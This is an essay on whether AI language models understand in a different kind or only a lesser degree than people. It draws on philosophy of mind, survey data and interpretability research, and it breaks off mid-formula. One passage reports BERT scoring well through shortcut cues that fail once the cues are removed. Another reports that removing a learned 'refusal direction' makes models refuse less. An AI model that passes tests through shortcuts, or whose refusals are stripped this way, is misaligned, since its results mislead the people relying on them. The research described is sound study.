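# Alien understanding in AI: a different kind or a lesser degree

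## What it would mean to understand differently

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. They learn to do this from very large collections of human writing. They now perform many tasks that a person could not do without understanding the subject, such as explaining a proof or finding the fault in a contract. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand the subject too, and some also disagree about the more basic question of whether understanding has to take the form it takes in people.

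In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022; journal version 2023) reduce the dispute to three questions. The first is whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in these models, because they link words to other words while people link words to experience. The second is whether the models form concepts like ours, and whether larger models form better ones. The third is whether, if they form no such concepts, enormous systems of statistical correlations can do what those concepts do for people, and perhaps things that people cannot do. If they can, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether to call this "competence without comprehension" or "a new, nonhuman form of understanding".

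Understanding here means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, in a way that makes it possible to explain, predict, apply and correct. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, sorts accounts of what this requires into two main families. In model-based accounts, understanding is a matter of what a system has inside it. In ability-based accounts, it is a matter of what the system can do, such as answer questions about what would happen if things had been different.

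### Correlations and causes

Mitchell and Krakauer's third question depends on the difference between two ways of knowing a subject. One is to have an explanatory model, a compact inner representation of what depends on what that can be used to work out many cases. The other is to have associative knowledge, stored statistical connections between items that allow prediction without a compact account of why the connections hold.

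Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the human preference for explanatory models with the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by having each one travel on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled on a larger circle. The scheme fitted the observations fairly well but didn't explain the sizes and speeds of the circles. Kepler replaced the circles with a single ellipse for each planet. Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers the Moon and a dropped stone. Each model was smaller than the one before relative to what it covered, and Newton's also gave a cause.

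A more compact model can predict less accurately. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks the answer up in a table of measurements. The second computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test the table gets 83 per cent right and the equation 76 per cent, because the equation describes an idealised fall without air resistance and the table records real falls. Someone who equates understanding with test scores will prefer the table, while someone who looks at inner structure will prefer the equation. The equation also gives predictions for times missing from the table.

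Language models have produced a real case of the same kind. One benchmark gave an argument and two statements, and asked which statement was consistent with the argument. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its denial. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the items so that these cues no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Nobody takes BERT's original score as a sign that it had a nonhuman understanding of arguments. It remains an open question whether "shortcut" is still the right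 word when the correlations are so numerous and fine-grained that they hold almost everywhere.

The astronomy example favours a difference of degree, though. Chen and colleagues mention a view, with roots in the work of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, on which Newton's model is deeper than Kepler's because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. This view ranks models on a single scale. If a language model is something like a gigantic Ptolemaic model, it would rank low on that scale, but its understanding would not be alien. For the difference to be one of kind, the associative system would have to succeed through an organisation of its own, and not just through an unfinished version of the compact one.

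### Degree and kind

Krakauer gave an everyday example of the distinction in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). People say that a car moves faster than a person on an even surface, not that it runs faster. Two runners differ in degree. They use the same muscles, tire in similar ways and can both take the stairs, and advice that helps one will mostly help the other. A car differs from them in kind. It is faster on a road but cannot take the stairs, and even complete knowledge of how runners fail would be almost no help in understanding how cars fail.

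Whether an AI system's understanding differs from human understanding in kind or only in degree matters to anyone who has to rely on the system. A teacher who sees a student solve an integral can assume that the student can add fractions, because people tend to acquire mathematical abilities in a certain order. The teacher could assume the same of a language model that differed from the student only in degree, but would need separate evidence if the model differed in kind.

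There are signs that findings about human understanding do not carry over well to AI. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) separates the degree of understanding from its form and remarks that people usually progress smoothly from beginner to expert, while AI systems are "jagged". He gives the example of systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems but can still assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Jaggedness only hints at a different kind of understanding, since people are uneven too, and a system could be high on some scales and low on others while still having the human kind. A firmer conclusion would require testing whether the same abilities occur together in AI systems as in people, whether they fail under the same conditions, and whether findings about people apply to AI.

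The car example also leaves open whether "understand" is a word like "run" or a word like "move". Much of the disagreement between the positions below is about this question.

### The main positions

The one-concept view holds that there is a single standard of understanding, which any mind, however strange, either meets or fails. The negative form of this view says that AI systems fail. Its best-known argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, which Chen and colleagues recount. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to produce suitable replies. The person seems to understand Chinese but does not. A common answer is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the person does not. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Mitchell and Krakauer cite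 on this side, argued in 2020 that a system which learns only to predict words learns the form of language but not its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one. Some philosophers reply that the people who wrote the training text had contact with the world, and that the model's words inherit that connection. On the negative view, a fluent answer is weak evidence that the next answer will be right.

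Others apply a single standard and conclude that current systems already meet it. According to Nguyen, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, believes that today's language models understand language and can have experiences "in the same way humans do", though Hinton does not appear to define understanding. A more developed version, which Mitchell and Krakauer also report, holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that language models capture important parts of meaning because they capture many of these relations. A single standard would be useful in practice because tests made for people would also be informative about machines. Its weakness is that the same score may not indicate the same abilities in both. GPT-4 scored within the top tenth on the American bar examination. In a human candidate, that score indicates legal experience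 and an ability to handle new cases, but Chen and colleagues point out that the model lacks the first and may lack the second.

The different-kind view is that some AI systems have a form of understanding with its own organisation, rather than a weaker version of human understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer write that one could argue for "new modes of understanding", and they mention the "alien" intuition that commentators found in AlphaZero's chess and AlphaFold's protein predictions. They expect large statistical models to suit problems that need vast recorded knowledge, and human understanding to suit problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms. The risk is that people will credit any system that works with "a different kind of understanding". Krakauer himself told Nautilus that language models do coordinate on meaning with their users, as someone does who hands over a spoon when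 asked. But he answered "Probably not" to the question of whether they understand in the more demanding sense, in which a person learns calculus and then applies it to a problem nobody had mentioned. Chen and colleagues allow for several senses of "understand", but this does not support the different-kind view, because a system could satisfy one sense and fail another without having any organisation of its own.

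Finally, some hold that the question is a category error. One scholar in Mitchell and Krakauer's survey calls intelligence and agency "the wrong categories" for language models. On this view, models are compressed stores of human knowledge, more like a library than a reader, and the useful questions are whose knowledge they pass on and how faithfully. The negative one-concept view treats models as candidates for understanding that fail, whereas this view doesn't treat them as candidates at all. The library comparison is weaker when a model works out the answer to a question that none of its sources answers, as current models sometimes do.

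### How researchers have divided

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrated the split with a survey of language researchers from May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480. That many people completed the survey, but *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the survey's own report, shows that the percentages come from the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5 per cent of all researchers who met that criterion.

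Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from images or other data. For models trained only on text, 61 per cent of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Only 36 per cent thought that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding, so some respondents apparently thought that a model could learn to understand from text alone but that its understanding could not be measured that way. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and offered no way to answer "yes, but differently". Between 3 and 5 per cent said the question was ill-posed, which was the closest option to the category-error position.

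In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about the related concept of intelligence. They collected 303 complete replies between November 2024 and January 2025, from fields that included neuroscience and cognitive science. Of the respondents, 29 per cent agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent. Between 54 and 59 per cent said that the models lacked generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, the three criteria that respondents most often considered relevant. The two surveys do not show a trend, since the first asked what some model could do in principle and the second asked about existing models. Both also predate the systems of 2026.

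### Four meanings of "alien"

People who find AI systems strange often call them alien. In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that the arrival of language models was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and began talking to us in an eerily human way. He then asked what sort of intelligence they had, if not human. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, titled an essay *An Alien Mind*, and at its end he wrote of "an alien intellect exceeding our own".

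*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates several things that such remarks can mean. One is an unusual profile of abilities, better than people's in some respects and worse in others. The paper places Pachocki here, and he does write that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". But his essay is at least as much about a second meaning, foreign goals. He argues that because the machine comes from a different process, nobody can assume that it holds human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. A third meaning concerns ideas that people would have been unlikely to think of but can follow and test once somebody states them, such as a research direction that no existing scientific community would have proposed. The fourth and strongest is that a model draws and uses distinctions for which no adequate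 human concept exists.

These four can occur separately. A pocket calculator has an unusual profile of abilities but no goals, and a system could pursue foreign goals using familiar concepts. None of the four is quite the same as a different kind of understanding, because a system might use only concepts that people share and still connect them and compute with them in its own way. Whether any system does so depends on its mechanism, meaning its parts and the steps by which they produce a result.

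### What happens inside a language model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which is the inner state that the model's layers share at that position in the text. There are often dozens of layers. Each one uses the current list to compute a change and adds that change to the list, so later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Some parts of a layer carry information from one position to another, so the list for "it" can come to hold information about the noun that "it" refers to. Other parts process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

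The layers follow rules that the network learns in training and that nobody writes by hand. An automatic procedure compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to make the right token a little more probable. Developers then train the network further on human ratings of its answers and, in recent systems, on problems that it solves by first writing out a chain of reasoning. All of this training selects for good output but doesn't specify how the network should produce it.

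Researchers who study a network's inner activity look for features, which are directions in that activity that stand for something, such as a place or a disease. The standard example comes from an older system that represents words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply the inner state *x* by the feature's direction *v*, entry by entry, and add up the products (*x* · *v*). A network can hold more features than its lists have entries because the directions may overlap slightly. As a result, a single number in a list rarely means anything by itself.

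A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a procedure. One simple and common circuit continues repeated patterns. When "Marie Curie" appears in a text, one component marks the position of "Curie" as preceded by "Marie". If "Marie" appears again, a component in a later layer uses that mark to locate "Curie" and raises the probability of "Curie" as the next token.

Finding a feature does not prove that the network uses it, since information can sit in the inner state without affecting the output. A representation, as the term is used here, is an inner state that tracks something and that the system uses because it tracks that thing. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to the inner state. If *v* has length one, they can delete the feature by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*, or strengthen it by adding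 a multiple of *v*, and then see what the network does. Pierucci and colleagues describe how Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse far less often, and adding it made them refuse more. This is good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal. It is weaker evidence about what the direction stands for, because a state that tracks harm and a state that merely triggers the wording of a refusal could both pass this test.

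## When a different mechanism makes a different kind

Suppose researchers work out how a language model performs a task and find that people do it differently. The model might lack understanding, have a different kind of understanding, or have the ordinary kind by unusual means. Philosophers of mind argued about these options long before language models existed, and two of their examples support opposing conclusions. In one, an imaginary machine talks just as a person would, but its workings seem to rule out intelligence. The other is the octopus, which seems to feel pain even though its nervous system is very unlike a human one.

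### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. There is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

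When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, so it would count as intelligent on any definition based only on behaviour and the capacity for it. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

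Block's conclusion allows for thinkers that work very differently from people. He imagines Martians who contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology differs from ours as if an engineer had chosen another option at every stage of the design. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He suggests that the lookup machine lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what the richness consists in. So Block sets a minimum standard for mechanisms, and very different mechanisms could meet it. Nothing in his argument suggests that the lookup machine has a different kind of understanding. Anyone who claims that a language model understands differently has to show first that it doesn't fail in the way this machine does.

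Block says that all the intelligence the lookup machine shows belongs to its programmers, since if it produces a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. One objection is that the intelligence of any program might then seem to belong to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with real mechanisms for learning would reach results that nobody had put into it. He says those results would be its own, much as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to develop it. The lookup machine is more like a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board.

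The argument does not depend on the machine's makers, though. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because the fault lies in its elementary processing. By the same reasoning, anyone who compares a language model to a library needs evidence that the model retrieves its answers rather than working them out.

Another reply is that the machine is physically impossible. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so his counterexample only has to be logically possible.

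Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could last. Speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, on his estimate of 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. A conversation of *t* seconds can therefore go in about 2^(17*t*) ways. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each, a machine with *N* bits can keep going for at most

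*t* = log₂(*N*) / 17 seconds.

Because of the logarithm, extra storage helps very little. A machine the size of the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes physicists consider meaningful, would last about 37 seconds, and a universe ten times as old would add about half a second. When Shieber allows for the time signals take to cross the machine, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than 6 seconds.

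Block's conceptual point still holds after this calculation. But in practice, anything that holds a sensible conversation for several minutes is not a lookup machine, so behaviour is better evidence about inner process than Block's example might suggest. Shieber therefore presented his result in a blog post called *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that a definition of intelligence could exclude systems whose search grows explosively with the length of the task. Block replied that this puts a condition on the inner process, which is what he had been arguing for.

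### Why no language model is a complete table

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different strings of 20 tokens, far more than the ten trillion (10^13) parameters a model might have. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even the 10^15 sensible sentences that Block supposed would outnumber the parameters by a hundred to one, and users routinely type much more than one sentence. A network can store somewhat more items than it has parameters, but not enough to make up this difference.

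This rules out a complete table, but not a system that combines many stored fragments of text, which is closer to what critics usually have in mind. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses two experiments to argue that some language model behaviour does not come from stored fragments either.

Li and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. At best, 99.99 per cent of the moves it produced were legal. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. Patel and Pavlick showed a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per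 cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They then shifted all the names systematically, so that every pairing was unfamiliar but the relations between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36 per cent. It cannot have memorised those pairings, so it had presumably learned something about how colours are arranged.

Some critics compare language models to a looser table, which groups inputs by shared features and retrieves an answer for the whole group. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that has no entry for the word "kitty". It returns the French *chaton* because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat". He replies that such groups are themselves representations of their members' shared features. This seems right, but a program that relies on shared letters still has no information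 about cats, even though it can handle new cases and is no longer Block's machine. The Othello result is also compatible with a large collection of partial rules about the board. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations he defends amount to understanding.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) start from the assumption that a language model is like Block's machine and ask what evidence would overturn it. They find that the models' abilities cast doubt on the assumption, but that firmly rejecting it depends on research into how the models learn and what happens inside them.

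### The same function in different bodies

The octopus example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1967 article, now known as *The Nature of Mental States*, which argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago, and an octopus has most of its nerve cells in its arms. If octopuses nevertheless feel pain, pain cannot be one type of brain state that all creatures in pain share. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes, its effects on behaviour and its connections to the creature's other states. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the general idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

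The argument does not make pain any less physical. As Block and Fodor explained a few years later, every episode of pain can be a physical event even if these events do not all belong to one physical type. Research on animal minds relies on a similar assumption. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) call it the cognition thesis, the view that cognition can arise in many structurally distinct systems if their parts are arranged in the right way.

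If understanding, like pain, can be realised by different mechanisms, then finding a strange mechanism in a language model would leave open whether the model understands in the ordinary sense. Multiple realisation therefore fits the one-concept view.

Eyes are a less disputed example than feelings, which nobody can check in an octopus. Octopuses and people separately evolved camera eyes, in which a single lens projects an image onto a retina. A human eye focuses by changing the shape of its lens, while an octopus eye moves the lens back and forth. In the human retina, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In the octopus, the fibres leave from behind the cells, so there is no blind spot.

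Philosophers often cite these eyes as a clear case of one function with two mechanisms, but Putnam mentioned them to concede that evolution sometimes produces nearly the same structure twice, so pain might have one physical basis everywhere. Whether the two eyes have the same mechanism evidently depends on how much detail one considers.

### Jade, corkscrews and levels of detail

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim argued that a single name can cover two kinds. "Jade" refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions. Suppose someone tests a thousand samples of jade, finds a property in all of them, and concludes that all jade has it. If every sample happened to be jadeite, the tests give no reason to expect the property in nephrite. Kim held that if pain has one mechanism in people and another in octopuses,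 then pain is like jade, and there would be a science of human pain and a science of octopus pain but no science of pain in general.

The worry for AI is that "understanding", like "jade", may be one name for two different kinds of thing. Thousands of studies of how people understand fractions would then support no conclusions about a language model, even if the model passed every test of fractions. Jerry Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that nobody had shown pain to be like jade. Research has to establish whether findings carry over from one creature to another, and a difference in mechanism does not settle this in advance.

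Lawrence Shapiro raised a dilemma in *Multiple Realizations* (2000). A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one open bottles in the same way, because the difference in metal doesn't affect how they pull the cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two geared arms work differently, but Shapiro argued that they then have little in common beyond removing corks, which all corkscrews do by definition. Differences in mechanism are therefore either trivial, in which case there is only one realisation, or important, in which case the two things share hardly any interesting laws.

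The example of the eyes suggests that the dilemma is too sharp. The eyes differ in how they focus, which is important, but they also share substantial laws of optics, such as the relation between pupil size and image sharpness. Shapiro could fairly answer that the laws hold for both eyes because both have a lens and an opening, so their mechanisms are partly the same. If so, findings carry over from one system to another only as far as the parts of the mechanism that produce those findings are alike. A language model and a person who both answer a question correctly may have only that result in common, just as two corkscrews may have in common only that they remove corks.

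In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that philosophers had been describing minds coarsely and brains finely. At a coarse level, people and octopuses can both be in pain, and their brains are also alike in some respects. At a fine level, their brains differ, but so do their pains, as do the pains of two people. One mental state seems to have many physical bases partly because the two descriptions differ in detail. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If someone describes human understanding as "grasping the rules of arithmetic" and a language model as thousands of interacting components, the model will look alien, but human arithmetic would look just as alien if described in terms of nerve cells.

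### What holds a kind together

These objections all assume that some groupings are better than others for drawing conclusions about new cases. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, which he developed from the late 1980s, explains why. On this account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins share a shape, a song, a diet and a way of nesting because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and live under similar pressures. No single property is required for membership, so a robin that cannot sing is still a robin. Someone who sees one robin can predict a good deal about the next, because the same mechanism produced the shared properties in both.

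Human understanding of a subject looks like a cluster of abilities that occur together. Someone who can explain why a bridge collapsed can usually also say what would have saved it, find the weak point in another design, and notice when a calculation has gone wrong. If a language model had some of these abilities without the others, or had them all for a different reason than people do, that would be evidence that its understanding was of a different kind, or that it had none.

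Boyd's account needs a way to tell when two mechanisms are the same. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), Carl Craver argued that this depends partly on people's interests. Any two mechanisms are alike if described abstractly enough and different if described in enough detail, and no fact about the world settles how much detail to use. Where one mechanism ends and the next begins also depends partly on interests. This matters for language models because many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some run programs or search the web. A researcher who wants to know what the network has learned will leave out the search engine, while a hospital that relies on the answers has good reason to include it, so the two may disagree about whether "the system" understands medicine.

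This does not make kinds arbitrary, because once we fix the purpose and the level of detail, the facts determine whether the properties occur together and why. In *Cognitive Ontology* (2023), Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that cognitive categories can be real kinds even where they do not match the categories of neuroscience. Psychologists often identify a cognitive state partly by its history or its relation to the environment, so two people can share a memory of the same event without sharing a type of brain state. If Khalidi is right, a diagram of a model's circuits may not be enough to show what kind of understanding the model has, because that may also depend on how the model acquired its abilities and what it uses them on.

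### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr drew a distinction in his book *Vision* (1982) that makes a choice of detail easier to state. Marr thought that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels, and he used a cash register as an example. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The register adds prices because addition gives the total that the customer should pay. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes to get the result. One register might use decimal digits, add from the right and carry, while another uses binary numbers. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

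Silicon and nerve cells differ in implementation, but multiple realisation gives a good reason not to treat that as a difference in kind of understanding. Two cash registers built from different parts can follow the same steps, make the same mistakes and respond to the same repairs. A stronger case for the different-kind view would be a difference at the algorithmic level, where a system might represent a subject differently from people and combine those representations by different steps.

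A comparison of a model's understanding with a person's must cover both their representations and the steps that use them. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto guides a driver who lines it up with a compass, and just as reliably misleads one who lines it up backwards. A language model might have the same "map" of a subject as a person but make mistakes the person doesn't, because it uses the map differently.

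Even agreement at the computational level is open to dispute. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps among AI researchers. Realists hold that there is one universal capacity of intelligence, which different systems approximate in different ways. Pluralists hold that there are several capacities with no common measure. Desert ants, for example, find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. A realist will say that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, by different means. A pluralist will reply that "path planning" is a description scientists impose on two creatures with different needs.

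A similar pluralist reply can be made for language models, since a model is trained to predict text, while a student wants to know why the bridge fell. But Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from any other. Talking about different kinds of understanding risks making the word "understanding" uninformative in the same way.

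### Three tests for a shared kind

We therefore need a way to tell kinds of understanding apart. The arguments above suggest three questions to ask about a person and an AI system that seem to understand the same subject. Do the same abilities occur together in both? Do those abilities fail under the same conditions? Do findings about one also hold for the other?

The question about abilities comes from Boyd's clusters, the one about findings from Kim's jade, and the one about failures from Marr and Shapiro. Systems that compute the same thing by different steps agree on most ordinary cases, so the differences that matter tend to show up in errors, on unfamiliar inputs and after damage. Bechtel, Mundale and Craver add that one should state the purpose and level of detail in advance and describe both systems at that level.

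The two eyes show how the tests work. Both form sharp images, follow moving objects and adjust to dim light, so the abilities occur together. A cloudy lens would blur the image in either eye, but the lens stiffening that makes older people need reading glasses would matter much less to an eye that focuses by moving its lens. Findings about the optics of one eye apply to the other, unlike findings about the blind spot. Whether the eyes count as one kind therefore depends on the purpose, and a camera designer could group them together where a retinal surgeon would separate them.

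Block's machine gives a clearer result, provided that the tests include interventions. For an hour, its replies match Aunt Bertha's, including her mistakes if the programmers were thorough. But if someone erases one recorded reply, the machine loses only that reply. A blow to Aunt Bertha's head would probably affect many related abilities together, rather than remove just one sentence, because her abilities depend on a common mechanism, while the machine's depend on separate entries on a tape.

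These tests are a practical aid, not a definition of a kind. None of these philosophers proposed them as a set, and they can give conflicting results. They also allow for intermediate cases, because properties can cluster more or less tightly and findings can carry over in part. Failing all three tests does not show that a system understands in its own way, because it might not understand at all. The different-kind view also needs positive evidence, such as abilities that occur together for a reason specific to that system and that extend to new cases.

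A difference in failures is evidence of a different kind of understanding only after researchers have ruled out other causes. Voudouris and colleagues warn that experiments can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate understanding. Psychologists once concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because dogs failed a task in which the experimenter moved a treat inside a container. Later work suggested that the container distracted the dogs and they followed it instead. Language models have often failed at sums with large numbers partly because their tokens split the numbers awkwardly, so some of those failures come from how the numbers are split rather than from a lack of understanding. The horse Clever Hans, by contrast, seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner.

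### Understanding as compression

One account of understanding would make most of these differences matters of degree. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something means having information about it in a compressed form from which one can produce what one needs. One person understands a subject better than another if she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation.

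Wilkenfeld takes his measure from a theory of learning known as minimum description length. To describe some data *D* with the help of a hypothesis *H*, one needs enough symbols to state the hypothesis, *L*(*H*), and enough to state the data given the hypothesis, *L*(*D* | *H*). The best hypothesis is the one that makes the sum

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

as small as possible. For a long sequence of alternating zeros and ones, the rule "alternate, starting with 0" is much shorter than the sequence. A rule that is too elaborate makes *L*(*H*) large, and a rule that is too crude leaves many exceptions to list in *L*(*D* | *H*). Wilkenfeld adds that short descriptions also tend to predict better, because a description that fits every accident of the old data will often be wrong about new data.

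His main example is a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an examination. The student could write the proof faster than a logician, but if he had forgotten one line, he would have been stuck. A logician remembers the main idea, the rules of the system and some general techniques, and rebuilds the proof from these.

This account places a table, a set of heuristics and a law on one scale of understanding. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries and gives no answer for 13 × 12. Heuristics such as "to multiply by 9, multiply by 10 and subtract the number" are short and cover more cases, but only of certain types. Long multiplication needs the products of single digits and a few rules, and it works for any two whole numbers. Someone who moves from the table to long multiplication understands multiplication better. On this view, as on the one that ranks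 Newton's model above Kepler's, a language model that relies on an enormous number of associations differs from a physicist only in degree.

The account suggests how a language model could come to understand. A system that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and Yetman notes that the best possible predictor of a body of data is also the best possible compressor. The writer Ted Chiang treated compression as a reason for scepticism when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image that has lost some detail in being compressed. If Wilkenfeld is right, compression alone is not a reason for scepticism, because a physicist's knowledge is compressed too.

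Wilkenfeld's account gives only limited support to the view that all differences are differences of degree, because it describes persons and ties useful compression to what a human mind can work with. Logicians can define all the usual logical connectives, such as "and" and "not", with a single symbol called the Sheffer stroke. The resulting system has fewer basic parts than ordinary logic, but most people find it harder to understand, and Wilkenfeld thinks this is because they can only memorise it. He also remarks that a computer could store a proof using patterns in its symbols that would be useless to a person. The length of a description therefore depends on the mind that has to use it, so a scale that ranks two students may not work for comparing a student with a language model.

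The other limit is that the length of a description does not determine its organisation. Two systems could compress a subject equally well by exploiting different regularities, and then make different mistakes. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) begins to account for organisation by treating the content of understanding as a network of connections that can also be compressed. Compression can measure how far a system has moved beyond a lookup table, which gives some content to the "richness" that Block could not define. The tests for a shared kind are still needed to find out whether two systems that compress a subject equally well also organise it in the same way.

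### Several kinds within human thought

The comparisons with machines so far treat human understanding as one kind, which Edouard Machery's *Doing without Concepts* (2009) gives a reason to doubt. Psychologists have long disagreed about what a concept is. Some say that a person's concept of a dog is a prototype, a summary of what dogs are typically like. Others say that it is a set of exemplars, memories of particular dogs, and others that it is a small theory that explains why dogs have the features they have. Experiments support each view. Machery argues that people have all three for the same category and use them in different tasks. He thinks the three have so little in common that psychologists should stop using the word "concept".

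They can also give different answers. A whale is like a fish according to a prototype based on shape and habitat, and a mammal according to a theory about how animals breathe and reproduce. Critics reply that the three work together closely enough to count as parts of one concept, or that they are one kind because they all do the same job, storing what a person knows about a category. The second reply is open to Shapiro's objection about corkscrews, since the three may have nothing else in common.

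If Machery is even partly right, some contrasts between people and machines also exist within a single person. A set of exemplars is much closer to associative knowledge than to an explanatory model, and people rely on exemplars every day. A language model that stores very many cases might then be quite unlike a person deriving a planet's orbit but fairly similar to the same person recognising a dog.

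## How language models add numbers

Addition is useful for comparing the inner steps of people and machines because most people have learned the same procedure for it. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. The answer is 95, and the same steps work for numbers of any length. Researchers have traced how several neural networks add, and none of the four mechanisms below involves carrying.

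### Adding on a circle

The most complete trace comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the kind of network behind language models to do modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number *p*, as the hours on a clock do at 12. With *p* = 113, there are 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30 per cent of these, with their answers. For a long time it apparently just memorised them, but it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

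The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing told it that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to place the numbers on circles. It puts the number *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. To add *b*, it turns further by 2π*kb*/*p*. It does this with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones. It then gives every possible answer *c* the score

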